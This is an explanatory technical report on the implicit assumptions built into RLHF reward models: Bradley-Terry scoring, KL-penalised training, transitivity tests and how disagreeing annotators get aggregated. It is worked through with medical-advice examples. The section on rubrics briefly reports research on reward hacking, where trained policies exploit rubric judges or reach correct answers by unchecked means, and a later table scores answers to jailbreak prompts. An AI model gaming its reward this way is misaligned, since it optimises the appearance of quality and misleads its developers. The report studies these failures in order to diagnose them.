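# Implicit assumptions in reward models and how to check them

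## What a reward model is and how assumptions get into it

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score for how good the answer is. Nobody knows how to write a formula for a helpful answer, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. So AI developers collect many such choices, train a reward model to predict them, and then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

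During this training, the score replaces human judgement on answers that no person has read. This works only if many assumptions hold. For example, the people who made the choices must have been able to tell a good answer from a bad one, and the qualities that led to their choices must also be desirable in other answers. Developers seldom write these assumptions down.

### From paired answers to a trained policy

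The standard recipe comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT models, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started with GPT-3, a language model that could only continue a text, and trained it to answer requests using answers that people had written. About 40 contractors then served as annotators, the people who say which answer is better (today an AI often does this job instead). An annotator ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs to compare.

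The researchers then fitted a reward model to the pairs. They started with a pretrained language model, called the reward model's base model, and replaced its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. In the last step, the language model being trained (the policy) wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely.

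To get from choices to scores, developers need a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The chance that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is then

P(A over B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Only the gap between the scores matters. If A scores 1 point more than B, the predicted chance is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding 100 to both scores changes nothing, so a reward score has no meaning on its own, and the preference data give no basis for comparing scores across prompts.

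Training adjusts the network so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

If the chosen answer is already 1 point ahead, the loss is 0.31. If it is 1 point behind, the loss is 1.31, and the pair has a larger effect on the network's update. When many annotators judge the same pair and 73% pick A, the average loss is lowest when A scores about 1 point higher. In *Lecture 2* of an online course on RLHF, Lambert derives the loss line by line and calls the Bradley-Terry model "a useful approximation."

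The policy could now simply chase the highest score, but the reward model has only seen certain kinds of answer and may be badly wrong about others. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from the model it started as. Call the starting model π₀ and the policy π. Training maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), and β sets the price. This KL penalty gives the problem an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use as their starting point:

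π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula gives the optimum because the objective for one prompt equals β log Z(x), which the policy cannot affect, minus β times the KL divergence between π and the right-hand side. That divergence is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. Training therefore multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β) and divides by Z(x), though real training runs only approximate this.

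Because of the exponential, a small β can turn a moderate majority among annotators into near-unanimity in the policy. Suppose the starting model gives answers A and B equally often, and A scores 1 point higher because 73% of annotators preferred it. With β = 1, the policy also gives A 73% of the time. With β = 0.1, it gives A exp(10), or about 22,000, times as often as B. A small β amplifies moderate mistakes in the same way.

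Rafailov and colleagues later showed how to train the policy directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. Their method still fits an implicit reward under the same Bradley-Terry rule, so most of what follows also applies to it.

### Where assumptions enter

In this report, an encoded assumption is a claim about good behaviour, or about how people judge it, that must be true for the reward model's scores to be right. The scores depend on this claim whether or not anyone ever believed it.

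Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace the claims behind reward models to the fields that RLHF borrows from. They separate assumptions, which an academic literature states openly and debates, from presumptions, which practitioners adopt by following common practice. The assumptions are mostly old. Aristotle discussed human preferences, and the idea that they can be measured runs from the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662 through Bentham's calculus of pleasures to Ramsey's 1931 work on probability. Reinforcement learning, whose methods come largely from control engineering, added the assumptions that a higher reward means better behaviour and that a best solution exists. Both are reasonable when the reward is, say, the energy a machine saves. Conversation has no comparable measure, but RLHF applies the same optimisation methods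 to it.

Their six presumptions belong to more recent practice:

- Finite data are enough to find optimal behaviour in a complex setting.
- It does no harm that people's preferences shift with time and context.
- Choices between pairs can stand for human values.
- One model can represent many users by aggregating them.
- The only preferences in the model come from the data collected for it.
- Training extracts users' preferences uniformly.

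Outsiders have had little chance to test these assumptions on commercial systems. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of the same course that companies keep their RLHF closed, so nobody else can check whether a trained model reflects the instructions its annotators received.

To find and fix an assumption, it helps more to ask where in the pipeline it entered than to follow the history of ideas, as that list does. It can enter through the mathematical form, the annotators, the choice of answers to compare, or the base model. For example, somebody asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with their blood pressure tablets. A confident answer is "Yes, at the usual dose." A cautious answer is "It depends on the tablets, because ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, with some of them, strain the kidneys, so ask a pharmacist." The cautious answer is better medical advice, but suppose 73% of annotators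 choose the confident one, and the reward model therefore scores it 1 point higher.

Part of the problem was there before anybody labelled anything. The Bradley-Terry formula has room for one score per answer to a given prompt, and no room for who is asking. A nurse who has already checked the prescription may want the short answer, and an eighty-year-old with weak kidneys needs the long one, but if they type the same words they get the same ranking. The formula also treats a crowd in which everybody wavers exactly like a crowd in which 73% firmly want confidence and 27% firmly want caution. And it leaves out the stakes: a 73% majority about pasta sauce produces the same gap as a 73% majority about drug interactions. Lambert and colleagues raise this last worry when they ask whether training should treat instructions about healthcare the same as food choices. (All this supposes that people's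 choices fit the formula at all, and often they do not.)

Assumptions also come from the annotators and their instructions. Ouyang and colleagues' annotators were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Two of them agreed about 73% of the time. This figure is unrelated to the 73% above, since two independent annotators would agree on only 61% of pairs if every pair had a score gap of 1. To save money, the researchers had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each, so the dataset doesn't record where others would have disagreed. The researchers also wrote the instructions, which put helpfulness to the user first for the training data. In the final evaluation they asked for truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about." An annotator who knows no pharmacology, following the training instructions, might well pick the confident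 ibuprofen answer because it looks more helpful. The reward model would then encode the assumption that what looks helpful to a paid reader is good for the patient.

Annotators can only choose among the answers they are shown, and somebody has to decide which answers those are. In the InstructGPT work, most came from a model that had so far been trained only on human-written examples. Suppose such a model tends to hedge when it would otherwise be wrong and to answer confidently when it is right. Its confident medical answers will then mostly be correct. Expert annotators will pick them because they are correct, but the reward model can predict those choices well by scoring confidence, and nothing in the data distinguishes confidence from correctness. The mistake shows up only when the policy, trained to increase its reward, begins to produce confident answers that are wrong, which were rare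 in the reward model's training data. Rafailov and colleagues give this as a reason for the KL penalty, which keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate.

No set of comparisons covers every question, but a reward model still scores any answer it is given. Where the comparisons don't apply, it relies on associations its base model learned from ordinary text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) discusses two reward models that came from the same developer and used the same preference data, but were built on different base models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. When the two models scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model ranked variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model favored variants of "Freedom". This is evidence against the assumption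 that all of a reward model's preferences come from the collected data. In the ibuprofen example, two companies with different base models could buy identical labels and still get different scores for an answer nobody had compared, perhaps one that leaves the decision to the patient.

The assumption that confident answers are better can enter at several of these places, and the remedy depends on which one. If annotators cannot judge whether medical answers are correct, hiring pharmacists as annotators is a good idea. But it helps very little if the dataset has no pairs in which the confident answer is wrong, because the pharmacists would pick the confident answer too.

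### Written rubrics and automatic checks

Learned reward models matter less than they did in 2022, and developers now have other sources of reward. For mathematics and programming, a program can compare the result with a known solution or run the tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends making tasks checkable whenever possible and using learned reward models for open-ended requests, which mostly can't be made checkable. The ibuprofen question is one of these requests.

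Rubrics fall between the two. They are written lists of criteria for a good answer, which an AI judge applies one by one before a program combines the results into a score. For the ibuprofen question, the criteria might include whether the answer names the risk to the kidneys and whether it sends the patient to a pharmacist. Writing the criteria down makes some assumptions visible but does not remove them. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubrics make training depend strongly on the quality of the judge, and a better judge helps only up to a point. In the experiments of *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges given the rubric favoured the trained model, while judges without it favoured the model from before training. The gains were mostly on criteria that reward the presence of something, such as completeness, and the rubric omitted important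 ways an answer could fail.

Some rubric systems also depend on pairwise preferences. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses them to train both the network that writes the rubrics and the judge that applies them, so assumptions again enter through the annotators, answer pairs and base models. Even a program that rewards a correct final answer does not check how the model reached it, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*.

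### Load-bearing assumptions

Any reward model encodes many assumptions, and most of them presumably do little harm. The ones worth checking are load-bearing, meaning that removing or replacing them would materially change what the trained policy does.

The term "load-bearing assumption" comes from planning. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) at RAND, an American research institute, described a method they had developed for the US Army to find the assumptions underlying an existing plan. They counted an assumption as important if its negation would lead to significant changes in the plan. Dewar's 2002 book of the same title replaced "important" with "load-bearing" and illustrated the term with a dinner for two. The plan depends on the guest being free that evening. That assumption is vulnerable on a first date and fairly safe on a spouse's birthday, but it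 is load-bearing in both cases. The assumption that the guest eats seafood may be just as load-bearing, and the planner may never think of it.

We can also test an assumption in a reward model by asking what would change if it were false, and we should still consider how much depends on the assumption separately from how likely it is to fail. The test is harder for reward models, though. A planner can imagine the dinner without the guest, but nobody can work out in their head what a policy would have become under a different reward, so the test requires another training run or a less demanding approximation.

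Checking the claim that confident medical answers are better involves three questions. Is the assumption present, meaning that the reward model scores an answer higher for being confident when all else is equal? Is it false, meaning that confidence does not make answers better for the people who ask? Does the policy depend on it, meaning that a policy trained without it would answer the ibuprofen question differently?

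Evidence that an assumption is present does not settle whether it is true or whether it affects the policy, and the same holds for evidence on either of the other two. The assumption that a wrong dose makes an answer worse is true and can affect the policy, so there is no reason to remove it. An assumption can also be present and false but have no effect. Suppose a reward model adds 2 points to every answer to a medical question, whatever the answer contains. The bonus makes no sense as a judgement of quality, but it does not change the policy, because adding the same bonus to every answer to a prompt cancels out in Z(x), as Rafailov and colleagues prove in general form.

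Whether an assumption in the reward model affects the policy also depends on the starting model and β. In the earlier ibuprofen example, the confident answer gets a 1-point bonus. If the starting model gives that answer only once for every billion times it gives the cautious one, training with β = 0.1 multiplies those odds by about 22,000, and the confident answer still appears only about once in 45,000 times. With β = 0.05, the factor is exp(20), about 485 million, and the policy gives the confident answer about a third of the time, even though the reward model is the same.

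## The assumption that quality is a single score

The Bradley-Terry formula predicts every choice between two answers from the gap between their scores. Real choices can break this rule in several ways. A reward model trained on such choices still produces scores, so the failure is easy to miss.

### What the formula requires

Take three answers to the ibuprofen question. Answer A is a full page on every known interaction, B is a short paragraph with a warning about the kidneys, and C is the single line "Yes, at the usual dose." Suppose 70% of annotators choose A over B because it is more thorough, and 70% choose B over C because of the warning. The formula now settles how A must do against C. A score gap equals the log-odds of the choice (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the opposite choice), and gaps add up:

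r(A) − r(C) = [r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] = 0.847 + 0.847 = 1.694.

A gap of 1.694 means that 84% of annotators choose A over C. If the true figure is 75%, no three scores match all three percentages.

Now suppose that 70% in fact choose C over A, because few people want to read a page about a painkiller. The choices then form a cycle that no scores can reproduce, since A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

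Training then finds the scores that minimize the total loss. The derivative of that loss with respect to r(A) is the number of wins the scores predict for A minus the number A had. If the network is flexible enough to score each answer independently, each answer's predicted wins equal its actual wins at the best fit. With 100 comparisons per pair, each answer wins 70 times against one rival and 30 times against the other, for a total of 100 wins in 200 comparisons. Equal scores predict 50 wins against each rival, which also total 100. So the best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

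The annotators had a clear preference in every pair, but the three answers get equal scores, as they would if the annotators had chosen at random. Training a policy on these scores with a KL penalty keeps the relative frequencies of the three answers the same as in the starting model.

In this example, a different consideration decides each pair. Cycles can also occur when people with consistent preferences disagree with each other, and *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out that three labelers are enough to produce one.

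The formula also assumes that annotators are equally erratic about everything. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) spells this out. Each answer has a fixed true value, and an annotator adds a personal error to each value and picks the answer with the larger total. The difference between the two errors must follow the standard logistic distribution for every pair of answers and every prompt. If annotators judge spelling reliably but mostly guess about pharmacology, a large difference in pharmacology produces a nearly even split, and the formula turns that into a small score gap. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models this by multiplying the true difference by a level of attention that varies from pair to pair.

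### Testing for a consistent order

Statisticians have several weaker conditions that they can test without assuming the exact formula. Suppose A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) defines three levels of stochastic transitivity:

- Weak: A beats C at least half the time.
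- Moderate: A beats C at least as often as the smaller of the other two percentages.
- Strong: A beats C at least as often as the larger of them.

If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, weak transitivity requires A to beat C at least 50% of the time, moderate transitivity at least 70%, and strong transitivity at least 80%. Bradley-Terry fixes the figure at about 90%. Weak transitivity is enough to rank the answers. Strong transitivity holds in every model where the chance of winning depends only on the score gap and never falls as the gap grows, because the gap between A and C is at least as large as the gap between A and B or between B and C. A violation of strong transitivity is therefore evidence against all such models, including Bradley-Terry.

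These tests need many judgements of every pair in a group of three or more answers. Ordinary preference data seldom contain them because, as Sun and colleagues note, each answer typically appears in only one comparison. The InstructGPT annotators did rank up to nine answers at a time, but a ranking cannot contain a cycle, so the pairs taken from it look transitive even if the same annotator would have produced a cycle when comparing the answers two at a time.

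Most tests also start from the hypothesis that transitivity holds and look for evidence against it, so a small, noisy dataset passes easily. In September 2026, Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, reversed the burden of proof. The starting hypothesis is that weak transitivity fails, and rejecting it is positive evidence for a consistent order. For three answers the test works like this:

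1. Record how often A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If the true percentages are all at least 50%, or all at most 50%, there is a cycle in one direction or the other. (Three exact ties are the one exception.)
2. For each direction, add up the evidence against it. A share x on the wrong side of 50% contributes 2n[x log(2x) + (1 − x) log(2 − 2x)], where n is the number of comparisons per pair. A share on the right side contributes nothing.
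3. Take the smaller of the two sums. If it exceeds 4.23, reject the cycle at the 5% level.

Suppose A wins 70 of 100 comparisons with B, and B wins 70 of 100 with C. If A also wins 84 of 100 against C, the statistic is about 33, and the order A, B, C is secure. If A wins only 55 of 100 against C, the statistic is 1.0 and a cycle remains possible. Ruling out the cycle at those same percentages would take more than 420 comparisons per pair.

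For larger groups of answers, the statistic is the smallest value over all triples. Toyoda proves that the threshold stays the same however many answers there are. But the test requires an equal number of independent judgements for every pair, so a developer would have to collect data specially for it. Passing the test also supports only a ranking, because choices can pass and still be far from the percentages that Bradley-Terry requires.

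### What language models choose

AI judges now supply many of the labels used to train reward models, so their consistency matters as much as people's. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (September 2026), Chawla, Thompson and Young tested strong transitivity on seven open-weight models from the DeepSeek, GPT-OSS, Gemma, OLMo and Qwen families, with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models compared pairs of items from four datasets of 50 items each, choosing the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should sacrifice, the larger US city, or the isotope with the longer half-life. Each model saw every pair repeatedly, under four prompt wordings and in both orders, with the options labelled by random letters.

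The researchers sorted the items by average win rate and measured, for each triple, how far the first item's win rate against the third fell short of what strong transitivity requires. To estimate how large a shortfall chance alone would produce, they fitted a curve relating the chance of winning to the gap in average win rate, assuming only that the chance never falls as the gap grows, and simulated 1,000 datasets from it. The real shortfalls were significantly larger than the simulated ones in nearly all combinations of model and dataset.

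Pooling different wordings or orders could create false cycles, so they repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of wording and order. The main text reports p < 0.01 for every model and dataset in these controls, but the detailed results are slightly weaker, with p ≤ 0.05 in every condition and 0.001 in most. The effect's size varied far more than its significance, with the median excess shortfall ranging from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to about 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the runaway car.

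Chawla and colleagues suggest that the violations occur because a model has several orderings, each internally consistent, and uses one at a time. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, seems to have one ordering that ranks Denver 41st in size among the 50 cities and others that rank it third. In most cases, a mixture of orderings predicted unseen pairs at least as well as a single ordering did.

That does not settle what caused the violations, though. For Gemma 4 31B on the runaway car, the mixture collapsed to one ordering, which satisfies strong transitivity and so cannot explain the violations the test found. A single ordering with uneven noise could also produce violations. If A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 88% of the time, and A beats C 60% of the time, the order is A, B, C, yet strong transitivity fails. The test rejects the combination of a single ordering and uniform, independent noise,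 both of which Bradley-Terry requires.

None of the four tasks involved judging answers to a user's request. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) studies AI judges that do this and reports cycles in 5–9% of evaluations across leading models. It treats the cycles mostly as random error, which its method removes by favouring choices that fit into a consistent chain.

Such rates are hard to interpret, because a judge that follows Bradley-Terry perfectly also produces cycles when it judges each pair once. If its true preference rates for the three pairs are 70%, 70% and 84%, about 15% of triples form cycles by chance. Developers who use AI judges can check for this by repeating the same comparisons many times, which averages out random error. If a cycle persists, it reflects the judge's actual preferences. Removing it from the data discards that information, and a single-score reward model cannot represent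 it.

### What people choose

The closest comparable test on people uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors see answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. Xing started with 57,477 comparisons, dropped ties and rarely compared pairs of models, and kept 15,001 votes on 74 pairs. If a single score per model explains the votes, the log-odds around every closed loop of comparisons sum to zero. The part of the log-odds that broke this rule made up 4.2% of their total squared size, compared with the 2.5% expected on average from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008).

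So a single score does not quite fit, but after correcting for noise, the best single score per model loses only about 0.0013 bits of information per comparison. For the 70% cycle among the ibuprofen answers, a single score per answer would lose 0.119 bits, about 90 times as much. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports something similar for a selection of models on the same site. The votes violate a total ordering, but GPT-4 beats each of the others more than half the time.

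Both analyses compare whole language models, averaging over thousands of prompts and voters. Xing warns that this averaging can create cycles, and it could presumably hide cycles for particular prompts. Neither dataset allows a direct test of the reward model's assumption, which would require people to choose many times among the same few answers to one prompt. There is some reason to expect violations. In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) write that researchers in any field rarely check the single-score assumption, and that their tests found substantial, previously unrecognized violations in real data.

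### What training recovers when the formula is wrong

Developers fit the formula whether or not it holds. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) explains in two parts what they get from doing so.

Their first result concerns when the formula is exactly right. It is enough that, for a given prompt, the winning and losing answers are drawn independently from two separate sources. The score of an answer is then log(p₊/p₋), where p₊ is its probability among winners and p₋ its probability among losers. Developers can arrange this by taking all the winners from a strong model and all the losers from a weak one. The formula then fits perfectly, but this doesn't prove that the scores are right, because they measure how typical an answer is of the strong model, including habits that have nothing to do with quality.

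The second result covers the remaining cases. Training finds the scores whose predicted percentages are closest to the real ones, as measured by KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. These weights can decide the ranking when the formula fails, but they make no difference when it holds and there is enough data.

In the earlier cycle, annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time. If the developers happen to compare A with B ten times as often as the other pairs, the best fit puts A's score about 0.71 above B's, with C's halfway between. It predicts that 59% of annotators choose A over C, but only 30% do. If the developers had compared B with C more often instead, B would have ranked highest. The annotators' preferences are the same in both cases, so the ranking depends on how often the developers compared each pair, which nobody intended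 as a value judgement.

Even without a cycle, and with equal numbers of comparisons, the fit can get the order wrong. In an example from Xing, A is the best answer, B the second best and C the worst, and the majority prefers the better answer in every pair, but annotators notice some differences much more easily than others. For instance, A might beat B 60% of the time, A might beat C 60% of the time, and B might beat C 88% of the time. Over 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins 120 times and B wins 128 times. The scores have to reproduce each answer's total wins, so B gets the highest score even though most annotators prefer A to B. More labels of the same kind would make the wrong ranking more certain.

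### Order and size

Sun and colleagues defend reward models by arguing that the percentages matter less than they seem to. If the goal is to pick the best answer, the scores only have to put the answers in the right order. Best-of-n sampling, for example, draws n answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, so doubling or cubing every score doesn't change which answer it keeps. They conclude that Bradley-Terry is one choice among several. As an alternative, they train an ordinary classifier to predict whether a single answer won or lost its comparison, and use its log-odds as the score. They report that the classifier worked well enough to be a practical option in a comparison of more than 12,000 runs with six base models and two datasets. Their argument assumes that a true score exists and that annotators grow more accurate as the true gap widens, so it doesn't cover cycles or the uneven attention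 in Xing's example.

It also covers only uses of the reward model that ignore the size of the gaps between scores. Training with a KL penalty depends on those gaps, because it multiplies each answer's probability by exp(reward/β). *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two answers that beat a decent reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. Few readers would notice the difference, but the score gap is 2.3. With β = 1, training raises the odds of the second answer relative to the first by a factor of 10, and with β = 0.1, by a factor of about 11 billion.

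To fix this, they replace the reward r with log σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference answer's score. The new reward is the logarithm of the probability of beating the reference, and it flattens out once an answer is clearly better. The order of the answers stays the same, but the factor of 10 becomes 1.01. In their experiments, policies trained on the transformed reward improved more for the same distance from the starting model. The method adds its own assumption, because somebody has to decide which reference answer is good enough. For helpfulness, they set r_ref at the 85th percentile of the starting model's own scores.

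The spread of the scores also affects how quickly training improves the policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers the starting policy tends to write, the policy improves slowly. This can happen even when the reward model orders pairs of answers accurately, so a policy can improve more slowly with a more accurate reward model than with a less accurate one.

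One change to the scores does no harm in standard training: a shift h(x) that depends only on the prompt x, like the earlier 2-point bonus for every answer to a medical question. It cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, where only gaps count, and it cancels in the trained policy:

π₀(y | x) exp((r + h)/β) / Σ π₀(y′ | x) exp((r′ + h)/β) = π₀(y | x) exp(r/β) / Σ π₀(y′ | x) exp(r′/β),

where r′ is the score of answer y′ and the sum runs over all possible answers. The factor exp(h/β) appears once on top and in every term below. An audit that compares average scores between topics may therefore find a large difference that has no effect.

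The shift does matter to anyone who uses scores as absolute numbers, for instance by discarding every answer below zero. A nonlinear transformation such as log σ(r) is also sensitive to it, which is one reason Wang and colleagues first subtract the score of a reference answer to the same prompt.

### Replacing the single score

One number per answer cannot represent a cycle, but a pairwise preference model, which reads both answers and predicts which one annotators prefer, can learn any pattern. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) notes that the computation needed to rank answers this way grows with the square of their number. Ranking 64 answers takes 64 scores from an ordinary reward model and 2,016 comparisons from a pairwise one.

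*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) reduces the computation needed by giving each answer a vector (a list of numbers) instead of a single score. For example, the answers could be points on a circle, where each beats those less than half a turn clockwise from it. Three points a third of a turn apart then form a cycle. To test this, the researchers built cyclic data from UltraFeedback, a dataset with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, by changing which quality decided the winner from one pair to the next. The test shows that the model can represent cycles, but because the researchers constructed them, it doesn't measure how common they are.

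Another fix is to keep the scores but stop assuming that the noise is the same for every answer. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a model to predict a distribution of ratings for each answer, so the spread can differ between answers. Bradley-Terry is the special case in which every distribution has the same fixed shape.

A preference model without scores gives the policy no score to maximise, so the policy needs another goal. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) takes one from game theory. Two policies each write an answer, and the one whose answer the preference model favours wins. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, which here means a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time.

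If we ignore the KL penalty, the equilibrium in the 70% cycle is to give each of the three answers a third of the time. Ordinary training leaves the starting model unchanged, because the fitted scores are equal. If that model gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, it continues to do so, although 64% of annotators would prefer C to a typical answer from it. In Xing's example, where A beats both rivals 60% of the time, the equilibrium is always to give A, but the reward model scores B highest.

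Nash learning gets these cases right if good behaviour means winning a majority in every pairing, which is itself an assumption. B may beat C 88% of the time because C is dangerous and B avoids the danger much better than A does. If so, a policy that always gives A is a mistake. The preference model must also be accurate for pairs of answers that only the new policies would write, just as a reward model must be for single answers. And if annotators overlooked something important, as Xing supposes, a more flexible model reproduces their choices more faithfully, including the oversight.

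## The assumption that annotators share one set of preferences

Developers usually pool the choices of many annotators and fit one reward model to all of them. This averages out random mistakes if the annotators share the same preferences. But if their preferences differ, the model's scores are a compromise between them, and the training loss determines which compromise.

### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not part of the reward model's input. Examples include the annotator's identity and, in a dataset that mixes choices made under several instructions, the instruction the annotator followed.

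"Distributional Preference Learning" describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Its developers ask customers which answers they prefer, and most customers come from high-income families. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students, so the reward model gives lower scores to answers that mention it. Training on these scores makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. Most users save a few seconds of reading, but some low-income students never learn how they could afford college.

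### How a single score settles disagreements

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to another randomly chosen answer. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short version of the proof. At the best fit, as in the 70% cycle earlier, each answer's predicted wins equal its actual wins. Let W(y) be the sum of answer y's actual win rates against all answers, counting the comparison with itself as half a win. Then

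W(y) = Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)),

where the sum runs over all answers z. Now replace r(y) with a variable t. The sum rises as t rises, and it is the same function of t for every answer. So an answer with a larger W must have a higher score. The equation is much older than language models: Halpern and colleagues trace it to the mathematician Zermelo, and Bradley and Terry later rediscovered it.

The three ibuprofen answers from earlier are a full page (A), a short paragraph with a kidney warning (B), and a one-line yes (C). Suppose 60% of annotators value thoroughness and rank them A, B, C. The other 40% dislike long answers but want the warning, and rank them B, C, A.

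| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

A wins a majority against each rival, but B wins the most comparisons overall because everybody prefers it to C. B's fitted score is therefore about 0.3 higher than A's. The reward model predicts that 58% of annotators prefer B to A, but only 40% do. If the starting model produces A and B equally often, training with β = 0.1 makes the policy produce B about 21 times as often as A.

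B may well be the better choice. Nobody ranks it last, whereas 40% of annotators rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over strong support, though critics say it favours bland answers. But a majority vote between A and B would choose A, and maximising total benefit would require knowing how strongly each group feels, which the annotators' choices don't record. Choosing among these rules is a value judgement, but nobody made it here. B ranked first because the developers minimised a standard loss.

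As with the earlier cycle, the outcome also depends on how often each answer appears in the comparisons. Here, the frequency of C can determine whether A or B scores highest, even though C is nobody's favourite. Suppose the developers draw both answers in each pair at random from a pool. B gets the highest score if C makes up more than a fifth of the pool, and A does if C makes up less. The language model that fills the pool may write the same short answer in many slightly different wordings, a problem that Halpern and colleagues discuss at length. This increases that answer's share of the pool, so the model's writing habits can affect which answer scores highest when annotators disagree.

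In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) tested how often this matters, using 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys. They estimated how much different groups of respondents liked each option, then varied how often each option came up for comparison. This could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top option for 136. Survey options differ from chatbot answers, so the rate for reward models could be quite different.

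A routine step in data preparation can also change the voting rule. Some developers collect several votes on each pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues note that fitting scores to these labels ranks answers by how many other answers they beat by majority vote (Copeland's rule). This rule puts A first in the example.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. If the 60% pretended to prefer C to B, B's total would fall to 0.8 and their favourite would win.

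### Predicting a spread of scores

To find out where hidden context matters, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. In one version, it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the chance that an annotator prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

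where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's mean is 1 point higher, two narrow spreads of 0.5 give A a 92% chance, and two wide spreads of 2 give it 64%. Another version predicts probabilities for ten fixed score levels. For a whole dataset, the researchers compute r², the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers' means. A low r² suggests a lot of hidden context.

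The researchers tested the method on a dataset of answer pairs from Anthropic. Annotators had judged half of the pairs by which answer was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, without labeling which criterion the annotators had used. They then gave the models pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above the safe one.

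| Reward model | Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Ten levels, mean score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten levels, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The method detected the mixture. In the version with means and standard deviations, r² was 0.53 for the combined data, compared with 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data. The reward model became safer because answers were ranked by a cautious score, the bottom 1% point of the predicted range, and not because it predicted a spread. A harmful but helpful answer does well under one instruction and badly under the other, so its range is wide and its bottom end is low. Ranking by the bottom end is another value judgement, since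 it scores each answer by the harshest plausible opinion of it.

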